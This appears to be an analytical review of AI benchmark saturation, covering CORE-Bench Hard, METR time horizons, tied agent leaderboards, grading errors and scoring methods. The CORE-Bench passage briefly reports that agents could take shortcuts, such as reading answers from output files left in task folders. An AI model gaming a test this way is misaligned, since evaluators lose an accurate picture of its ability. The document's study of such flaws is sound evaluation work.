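CORE-Bench Hard went from unsolved to nearly solved in a little over a year. Each of its 45 tasks gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper, but no detailed instructions for running the code. The agent has to install the necessary software, run the analysis and answer questions about the output. The best score was 21% at release in September 2024. A year later, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed GPT-4.1 at 33.3% and GPT-5 at 26.7%, both with CORE-Agent, the scaffold that the benchmark's makers supply.

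In December 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted results for Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. The automatic grader gave it 78%, and the benchmark's makers raised that to 95% after correcting grading errors by hand.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) investigated what the benchmark could still measure. They first read the agents' logs, using a language model to flag suspicious runs. Fifteen tasks had errors such as wrong reference answers or unsolvable questions. In 20 tasks, agents could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from an output file left in the folder. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into these faults.

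After they fixed or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, the corrected version had 39 tasks. Scores stayed near the top. Opus 4.6 with CORE-Agent solved all 39, and several other agents solved 38, so the shortcuts do not explain the saturation. But the small number of tasks contributes to it. GPT-5 solved 33 of the 39 tasks (84.6%), and the 95% confidence interval for that score, 70% to 93%, overlaps with the interval for a perfect score, which starts at 91%.

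The high scores also carried over to new subjects. On 19 tasks mostly from physics, engineering and economics, which the original test set did not cover, the top five of 12 agents scored between 89.5% and 100%. If developers had only tuned their agents to the original tasks, scores should have fallen more. However, the team removed five of the tasks after examining agents' wrong answers. This weakens the check, because cleaning a test by looking mainly at failures tends to raise scores, even when each removal is justified.

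Agents with tied accuracy still differed in other ways:

- **Cost.** GPT-5.3-Codex and a high-effort setting of GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4%, but the first cost about 60% less to run.
- **Reliability.** Five agents attempted the tasks five more times each. They succeeded in 93% of runs but put their average confidence at 32%, and no agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance.
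- **Scaffold.** GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold, and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and a third scaffold, OpenCode, but the two disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks.
- **Method.** Attempts that repaired a paper's own code succeeded 95% of the time, against 68% for attempts that rewrote it from scratch.

The team also ran a randomised trial in which five evaluators tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, with or without an agent, in 50 sessions. Working without the agent took 2.11 times as long. That probably understates the agent's benefit, since five of the 25 unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. However, the evaluators were members of the research team, and nobody checked the reproduced results beyond comparing them with the papers.

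Nadgir and colleagues argue that researchers discard useful information when they retire a benchmark as soon as agents tie on accuracy. The argument is strong for someone choosing which agent to buy, because cost and failure patterns may matter more than a few points of accuracy. It is weaker for anyone tracking how far the frontier has advanced. In their small sample, the more accurate agents were also more consistent, so reliability added little to the ranking, and the trial with people used papers from outside the benchmark.

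### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to avoid a fixed ceiling by measuring how long a task an agent can complete. It works as follows:

1. METR collects software and research-engineering tasks that range from a few seconds to many hours of human work.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length, and METR estimates the length where it has no successful attempt.
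3. An AI agent attempts the same tasks.
4. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

The predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve. This is one half when *t* equals *h*, so an agent with a five-hour horizon has even odds on tasks that take a person about five hours. The agent itself may need much less time.

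Although the horizon has no upper limit, METR's tasks have a maximum length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Once an agent passes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate. Suppose an agent passes 75% of tasks that take people 12 hours. Its horizon is 25 hours if *b* is 1.5, and 52 hours if *b* is 0.75. To determine which estimate is right, METR would need results on tasks that take people well over 12 hours.

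METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) describes an attempt to prevent this problem. The task suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, so the other lengths were estimates. The larger suite narrowed the interval around Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon, and the interval's upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

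The improvement did not last long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra, who works at METR, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She called the suite "nearly saturated" and said it was very hard to tell different levels of ability apart in that range. Of the suite's 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

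| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

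The measure works best in the middle of the range, around o3, where many tasks fall on both sides of the horizon. Like an ordinary benchmark, it loses information away from the middle, but the loss appears as a wide interval instead of tied scores.

The trend over time is more robust than the individual estimates, though it also depends on the tasks. Horizons since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the original suite and every 131 days on the enlarged one. The doubling time shortened partly because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

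ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons changed much more. For example, accounting for failed human attempts changed them by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

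Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in early horizons may reflect this flat part of the curve.

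Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure the best agents through the end of 2026. One difficulty is that very long projects usually break down into shorter pieces, so a month-long task may test mostly the same ability as several week-long ones. METR nonetheless published a new version on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

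*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is between the doubling times METR calculated in January, which were 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024.

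Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. In one task they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated none of the designs as clearly useful. In another they graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America links the difference to reinforcement learning, a training method that works best when a program can check whether an answer is right. Longer tasks alone would not reveal this weakness, so the open-ended additions may help keep the suite informative.

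### Whether the agent benchmarks were faster

The table applies the 90% rule to all the benchmarks with a percentage score. It adds SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from specialists in many fields. METR's horizons have no maximum, so the rule does not apply to them.

| Benchmark | Released | Early best score (%) | Human score (%) | First score of 90% or more | Lifetime (months) |
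|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet competition | 2010 | 71.8 | 94.9 | 2014 | about 48 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70 | 87.1 | December 2019 | 20 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 | 20 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about 20 | about 64 | December 2025 | 73 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9 | 89.8 (estimate) | December 2023 | 39 |
| HumanEval | July 2021 | 28.8 | none | May 2024 (without a scaffold) | 34 |
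| GSM8K | October 2021 | 55 | none | March 2023 | 17 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39 | about 70 | November 2025 | 24 |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 72.6 | none | by August 2026 | at most 26 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 9 | none | not by August 2026 (64.7 with tools) | over 19 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5 | about 60 | by August 2026 | at most 17 |
| **Agent:** OSWorld | April 2024 | 12.2 | 72.4 | not by February 2026 (72.7) | over 22 |
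| **Agent:** SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2 | none | not by February 2026 (80.9) | over 18 |
| **Agent:** CORE-Bench Hard | September 2024 | 21 | none | December 2025 (after hand correction) | 15 |
| **Agent:** SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | 23.3 | none | not within 8 months (80.3) | over 8 |

CORE-Bench Hard reached 90% fastest, but only if the hand-corrected score counts. SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld did not reach 90% within 18 months. Of the 11 tests that ask for an answer, GSM8K and ARC-AGI-2 reached 90% in that time, and MMLU-Pro may have. One of three agent benchmarks is not a meaningfully higher rate than two or three of 11 answer-based tests.

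The rule overstates how long SWE-bench Verified was useful, because a benchmark can become useless before any system reaches 90%. Its useful life was 18 months if we count up to February 2026, when OpenAI dropped it. METR's suite would also look short-lived. METR published the first version in March 2025, and a year later Cotra described the enlarged version as nearly saturated, about five weeks after METR released it. These cases favour the claim that agent benchmarks wear out faster, but they depend on the judgement of the people who run or use each test.

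A benchmark's lifetime also depends on its starting score. MMLU-Pro began at 72.6%, so it had much less room for improvement than OSWorld, which began at 12.2%. One way to adjust for this is to measure how long the ratio of passes to failures took to double. It doubled about every 5 months on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, and every 2 to 2.5 months on CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-Bench Pro. On the older tests, from ImageNet to GSM8K, doubling took between 5 and 20 months. By this measure, scores appear to rise faster on agent benchmarks.

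Most of that difference disappears when agent benchmarks are compared with other tests from the same years. The ratio doubled about every 2 months on ARC-AGI-2, every 4.5 months on Humanity's Last Exam and every 6 months on GPQA Diamond, but only every 13 months on MMLU-Pro. Scores on recent benchmarks of both kinds have mostly risen faster than scores on older ones, which suggests that faster model progress explains much of the apparent speed of gains on agent benchmarks.

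That progress has also been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their efforts and a program can check the answers. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro consist of programming tasks, and CORE-Bench Hard requires running and repairing other people's code. Scores on these benchmarks might have risen just as quickly if the tasks had required only a single answer. Testing this would require a single-answer benchmark on the same subject, of similar age and initial difficulty, and none of the benchmarks covered here fits that description.

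Scaffold changes can also cause sudden jumps on agent benchmarks. On the corrected CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4's scores with two scaffolds differed by 44 points, which is more than most gains from one model generation to the next. An agent benchmark can therefore seem far from solved for a year and then saturate in a single step when someone pairs an existing model with a better scaffold. This doesn't require overfitting, and it affects agent benchmarks more specifically than general model progress does. HumanEval's history suggests that scaffolds can cause similar jumps on single-answer tests, but model makers usually report scores on those tests without a scaffold.

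The selection of cases probably makes benchmarks seem to saturate faster than they do, because people write about a benchmark when its scores climb quickly, and a test that nobody runs cannot saturate. Several current tests remain far from their ceilings. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, the best score Agarwal and Jain found was 30.2%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its general index of capabilities. Neither result shows how long these tests will remain difficult, and SWE-Bench Pro also looked difficult when it was new.

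Harder replacements also cost more to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that GPQA's price of roughly $100,000 shocked many academics in 2024, and argues that the cost keeps rising as models improve, even counting only the human attempts needed for comparison. This expense has affected METR's suite, where people had completed only a few of the longest tasks and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

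## Whether leaderboards can still tell the best systems apart

The 90% rule cannot detect a tie among leaders that score below 90%. Two 2026 studies looked for ties directly. Akhtar and colleagues calculated a saturation index for 60 benchmarks. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, tested which of the top agents on three leaderboards really differ.

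### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues took most of their benchmarks from 61 reports in which large AI developers had presented new models. They kept only text-based tests with clear scoring rules and reasonably current leaderboards. For each benchmark, they calculated the index as follows:

1. Take the scores of the best and fifth-best models, *s*₁ and *s*₅, as fractions between 0 and 1.
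2. Replace the number of tasks, *n*, with an "effective" number *m* = *n*^α. The default α is 0.5, which makes *m* the square root of *n*.
3. Calculate the standard error of the difference between the scores, SE = √((*s*₁(1−*s*₁) + *s*₅(1−*s*₅)) / *m*).
4. Divide the difference by its standard error: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.
5. The index is *S* = exp(−*R*²).

*S* is 1 when the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an *S* of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

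Suppose the best model scores 80.0% and the fifth 76.4% on 500 tasks, about the range of the official top ten on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026. Using the square root of 500, about 22, as the number of tasks gives a standard error of 12.3 points, an *R* of 0.29 and an *S* of 0.92, or "very high". Using all 500 tasks with the same scores gives a standard error of 2.6 points, an *R* of 1.38 and an *S* of 0.15, or "low".

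The default α of 0.5 is a convention and does not estimate how uncertain the scores are. Akhtar and colleagues shrink *n* because their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand tasks, and the largest would otherwise get very low values almost automatically. When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks, but the finding that nearly half are saturated depends heavily on the choice of α.

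| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap between first and fifth (points) | *S* with the default | *S* with all tasks counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Worked example | 500 | 3.6 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

The categories also don't match a standard significance test. The usual 5% threshold is *R* = 1.96, which corresponds to an *S* of 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam has an *R* of 1.23 with the default settings, so its top five systems would count as tied under the paper's criterion, yet the paper describes the benchmark as still discriminating strongly. That description is right, since *R* would be 8.7 if all 2,500 questions were counted.

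The index also doesn't show whether scores are close to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leader is always at it. MATH-500, whose top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, gets the same *S* as the worked example, where a fifth of the tasks remain unsolved. LiveBench, a regularly updated test of mixed skills, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation, so the 29 benchmarks include some that have stagnated as well as some that are saturated.

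### Age, size, secrecy and expert authors

Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% had an index of at least 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and test size had the most consistent associations with the index in a regression that also included properties such as language, answer format and how the tasks were written. The regression fitted the data closely (*R*² of 0.88), but a model with so many predictors can fit 60 benchmarks well and still predict new ones poorly.

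Akhtar and colleagues suggest that old benchmarks saturate because developers have optimised against them repeatedly. If so, heavily used benchmarks should be more saturated than neglected ones of the same age. But after adjustment for age, saturation correlated only weakly with citations (0.22, *p* = 0.12) and hardly at all with the number of appearances in developers' reports (0.05, *p* = 0.73). A simpler explanation is that people wrote the older benchmarks to challenge weaker models. The study compares benchmarks at one point in time, so its data cannot show which explanation is right.

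Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower *S* when the same scores come from more tasks. If the models in the worked example had the same scores on 5,000 tasks, *S* would fall from 0.92 to 0.76, and on 50,000 tasks to 0.43. The association therefore doesn't show that large tests stay difficult for longer.

The result about secrecy is the weakest. Benchmarks with private test data were about as saturated as public ones, and according to the abstract on the conference's website, hiding test data "shows no protective effect". However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, compared with 29 of the 56 public ones, an exact test would have given a *p*-value of 0.11, above the usual threshold for significance. Secrecy is also meant to prevent contamination from inflating scores. Even if it did that perfectly, the top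 models would still tie once they had all learned the skill.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and some, such as the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard, remain unsaturated after years of use. But the crowdsourced benchmarks are older overall, so few can be compared with expert-written ones of similar age. Expert authorship also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will last, since experts wrote MATH-500, which is saturated. Experts may simply write harder questions, in which case the advantage would last only until models can answer them.

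Two other supposed safeguards made no clear difference. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks test agents: SWE-bench, τ-Bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether agent benchmarks saturate sooner.

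### Ties at the top of agent leaderboards

Dong and colleagues looked at agents directly, using results for individual tasks. They covered SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified (the repaired version of the computer-use benchmark) and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They sorted the top ten on each leaderboard into tiers:

1. The best agent leads tier 1.
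2. Going down the ranking, each agent joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader.
3. An agent that is significantly worse starts a new tier and becomes its leader.

The test repeatedly shuffled the agents' names within each task and recalculated all the gaps between agents to find what differences luck could produce. It keeps the chance of finding even one false difference at about 5%, however many pairs of agents it compares.

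In September 2024, a month after SWE-bench Verified came out, its top ten systems spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Since March 2025, the top ten have formed only one or two. By September 2026, they were within 3.6 points of each other and formed a single tier. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed a single tier. OSWorld-Verified had two tiers, with two agents ahead of the rest, though only seven of its top ten had released results by task. No two systems in adjacent ranks differed significantly on any of the three leaderboards.

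By this measure, SWE-bench Verified lost most of its ability to rank the leading systems within seven months, although OpenAI went on using it for almost another year. Some problems remained unsolved even in September 2026, when the best agent on the official leaderboard failed a fifth of the tasks and the top ten together could solve 91%.

Agents in the same tier may still differ in ability. The smallest difference the test can reliably detect on SWE-bench Verified is about 6.3 points, and the largest gap between neighbouring agents was 1.4 points, so real differences of a point or two would go unnoticed. The number of tiers is also uncertain. When Dong and colleagues resampled the 500 tasks, the top ten split into two tiers 59% of the time.

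Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different test in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. They compared each pair of neighbouring agents in the top 30 only on the tasks that one solved and the other did not, since the other tasks don't show which agent is better. A typical pair had 61 such tasks, split 31 to 30. The split would have to be about 39 to 22, a lead of 3.4 points, for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and none of the 29 pairs came close to that.

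On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs among 24 systems whose scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%. The tie is therefore specific to a group of similar systems on a 500-task benchmark, and the SWE-bench format can still reveal larger differences.

The top ten agents in this study all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, leaving 164 that could distinguish them. Among the leading agents, the stronger agent in a pair typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved, compared with the 77.4% expected if their successes were unrelated.

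This overlap limits what organisers can do. Deleting the tasks that every leader passes or fails widens the range of scores but doesn't help tell the leaders apart, because those tasks never separated them. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 on the 209 tasks that distinguished the top 20, the range grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but they still couldn't separate any neighbouring pair. Organisers could add tasks of the same kind, but separating typical neighbours among the leaders would take about 26,000. If the new tasks favoured one agent more consistently, about 900 could be enough.

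### Test errors that exceed the gaps

All these calculations assume that the benchmark graded each attempt correctly. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) checked this in *SWE-ABS* by having a language model write stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. Some of the new tests ran code that the original tests had missed. For others, the model first wrote plausible but faulty fixes that passed the existing tests, then wrote tests to catch them.

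Stricter tests rejected 19.8% of the 11,041 solutions from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. In one task, the correct fix converted a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 fixes without the conversion passed.

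Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict, because they required details specific to the official fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the final results, but may have missed a few others.

Dong and colleagues found that wrongly accepted solutions inflate some scores more than others. The stricter tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of an agent's passing solutions, and this rate varied across agents by about 2 points more than chance would explain. Adjacent agents on the leaderboard are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

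Correcting the verdicts reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbouring agents whose scores had differed. About 8 pairs also reversed when Dong and colleagues deleted the same share of passes at random, so the order of neighbours was mostly noise both before and after the correction. Better tests did help to identify a leading group, shrinking the top tier from 23 of the 30 agents to 5.

Graders can also reject good work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the grader had rejected a valid result or because the task was broken.

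Replacing a benchmark with a harder one does not necessarily reduce such errors. On a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, stricter tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The sample contained only tasks that at least one agent had passed, which makes a large drop more likely. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

### Why a higher pass mark is not enough

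Most agent benchmarks record only whether an attempt passed. Dong and colleagues argue that this throws away information about the best agents, because an attempt that barely meets the standard earns as much as one that far exceeds it. Their alternative is graded credit, with room above the standard:

credit = min(3, max(0, log(*J*/*J*base) / log(*J*ref/*J*base)))

Here *J* is the quantity the task measures, such as how many times faster a program runs. *J*base is a baseline, and *J*ref is a reference such as an expert's solution. An attempt earns 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reference, and an invalid attempt earns 0 regardless of its *J*. The logarithm gives equal credit for equal ratios, so going from 2 to 4 times the original speed earns as much as going from 4 to 8. The limit of 3 stops a single task from dominating the average.

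The table shows the effect on a task where the baseline is the original speed and an expert made the program twice as fast.

| Speed achieved | Pass mark at 2 times | Pass mark at 6 times | Partial credit, capped at the expert | Graded credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 times | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 times | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Raising the pass mark from 2 to 6 separates the two best agents but makes the three weakest look the same, because a pass mark only distinguishes agents that reach it from those that don't. Graded credit distinguishes all four.

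ALE-Bench is a set of 40 programming contests in which there is always room for a better solution. Its official score, based on contest performance, splits the top ten models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues rescored the same attempts as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten fell into a single tier. Giving partial credit up to the median human's level did not help, but graded credit that extended above that level restored the three tiers. Nearly half of all attempts had beaten the median human, and the first two rescoring methods discarded the differences among them.

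They also divided the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, to see how each scoring rule would cope as models improved:

| Scoring rule | Tiers among the earlier top ten | Tiers among the later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass mark at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark that best separated the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
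| Six pass marks per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Graded credit | 2 | 3 | 0% |

No single pass mark separated both groups. This supports the argument that raising the pass mark shifts the range of ability a benchmark can measure, while graded credit widens it. However, the evidence comes mainly from one benchmark, and with only 40 tasks, any count above two tiers is sensitive to how the test is calibrated. Dong and colleagues also had to estimate the release dates of 63 of the later models. They changed the pass mark on fixed tasks, whereas a successor benchmark usually has new tasks as well.

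### Where graded credit did not help

Dong and colleagues applied the same comparison to every benchmark they could find with suitable data. In AlgoTune and SWE-fficiency, agents try to make code faster, and in MLE-bench they enter machine-learning competitions. The METR data come from the tasks METR uses to estimate time horizons.

| Benchmark | Attempts that beat the reference | Tiers, official score | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, capped credit | Tiers, graded credit |
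|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | pass/fail | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR tasks | 3.7% | pass/fail | 3 | 3 | no data |

Graded credit helped separate the leaders on ALE-Bench and AlgoTune, where many attempts had beaten the reference. On MLE-bench, pass/fail scoring already separated the leaders well, and extreme values in some competitions made the graded score noisier. SWE-fficiency's official score is already continuous but did worst, because it uses a type of average in which failed tasks dominate, and this hides the differences that a finer score would otherwise show.

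Many agent tasks also can only be graded as success or failure. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks compare a measured quantity with a threshold, such as a task to speed up a slow database query. They found no such tasks in samples of 20 or 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench, a later version of τ-Bench. A bug is usually either fixed or not, so these benchmarks would need different tasks for graded credit to be useful.

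Dong and colleagues ran four models three times each on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks and recorded the measurements, such as program speed, that pass/fail scoring normally discards. Pass/fail scoring tied three of the models. On a task about optimising an investment portfolio, all three always passed, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times faster, while the other two made it only 1.3 times faster. Across all 13 tasks, the measurements separated only one more pair of models than pass/fail scoring did, and that result was borderline. It is also uncertain whether such differences reflect capability, because an agent that stops once it meets the requirement may be as capable as one that keeps going.

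Cost is easier to compare. Among tied agents in Terminal-Bench 2.0's top ten, the typical cost of an attempt ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost separately, because a combined score would depend mostly on the weight given to cost.

### What a leaderboard cannot show

A leaderboard covers only the systems that someone chose to run. Willison (2026) notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that the official SWE-bench rankings are seldom updated. The entries that Liu and colleagues downloaded in July 2026 all dated from 2025 or earlier. On 1 September 2026, the official top ten scored between 76% and 80%. In the testing firm Vals AI's results for newer models on the same 500 tasks that day, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 97.0% and the fifth model scored 95.4%.

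Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 36 of the 51 that none of Liu and colleagues' top ten had solved. The tie on the official leaderboard therefore reflected stagnation, which newer models had already ended. Vals AI's top five are also close together, but near the ceiling, and the firm has stopped running the benchmark on new models. The default saturation index for these five is 0.92, the same as for the worked example with scores around 78%.

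Scores from different sources are hard to combine. Epoch AI notes on its SWE-bench page that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. The official SWE-bench site warns that even results from two versions of its own simple scaffold may not be comparable.

A system's score varies between runs and with the computing setup, and a comparison of single runs misses this noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a system's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Either effect can be larger than the gap between first and tenth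 place on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

Comparing one developer's models over time is not much easier. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, from seven companies between 2024 and 2026. Only about a third of the agent results in a card were comparable with those for the company's previous flagship, meaning that both used the same benchmark, version, tasks and harness.

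By their count, the last flagship card to include SWE-bench Verified appeared in April 2026, the month The Next Web (2026) reported a score of 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. That date may be too early, because Digital Applied (2026) lists a score of 95% from the June card for Claude Fable 5. The count shows that developers change agent benchmarks often, but not that they change them more often than other benchmarks, because it covers only agent results.

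A leaderboard doesn't show why its top agents tied. They may have used similar models, those models may have seen the same fixes in training, or the remaining tasks may have been very hard or had faulty tests. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that difficulty played a part. Software developers had estimated that 33% of the tasks no leader solved would take over an hour, and that about half of the tasks every leader solved would take under 15 minutes. The leaders did not do detectably better on older tasks, but this is only weak evidence against contamination, because later models could have seen both old and new tasks.

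None of these studies observed how teams built their agents. They cannot distinguish a team that tuned its system on the benchmark's tasks for months from one that ran the benchmark once, so they do not test whether production feedback loops contribute to the ties.

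## What happens when models face freshly made tests

Leaderboards only show how systems score on tests that developers have already seen. Researchers can find out how much of a score reflects ability by building a second test the same way as the first and running existing models on it. Developers could not have trained or tuned those models on the new items, which did not exist at the time.

Scores usually fall on the new test, but a fall alone does not prove overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divide the drop into three parts:

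- The adaptivity gap is the amount by which tuning on the old test inflated the old score.
- The distribution gap is the change in accuracy that comes from a difference between the two kinds of items, for example because the new ones are harder.
- The remainder is sampling error, the luck of which items ended up in the new test.

With 10,000 new items, sampling error is at most about 1 point. Researchers cannot tell from one model's scores how much of the remaining gap between the old and new tests comes from harder items and how much from adaptive overfitting, but they can by comparing many models from different years. Harder items lower the scores of old and recent models alike and leave the ranking almost unchanged. Adaptive overfitting should hurt later models more, because their developers had more results from the old test to learn from, so their lead over earlier models should shrink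 on the new test.

Harder items lower accuracy by fewer points for a model near 100% than for one with a middling score. Recht and colleagues describe this with a simple model, in which a system of skill *s* gets an item of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the system's accuracy is Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). A new test with a higher μ and the same σ therefore lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by the same amount for every system. If that amount is 0.45, a system at 98.4% falls to 95.5% and one at 85.6% falls to 73%.

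### Photographs

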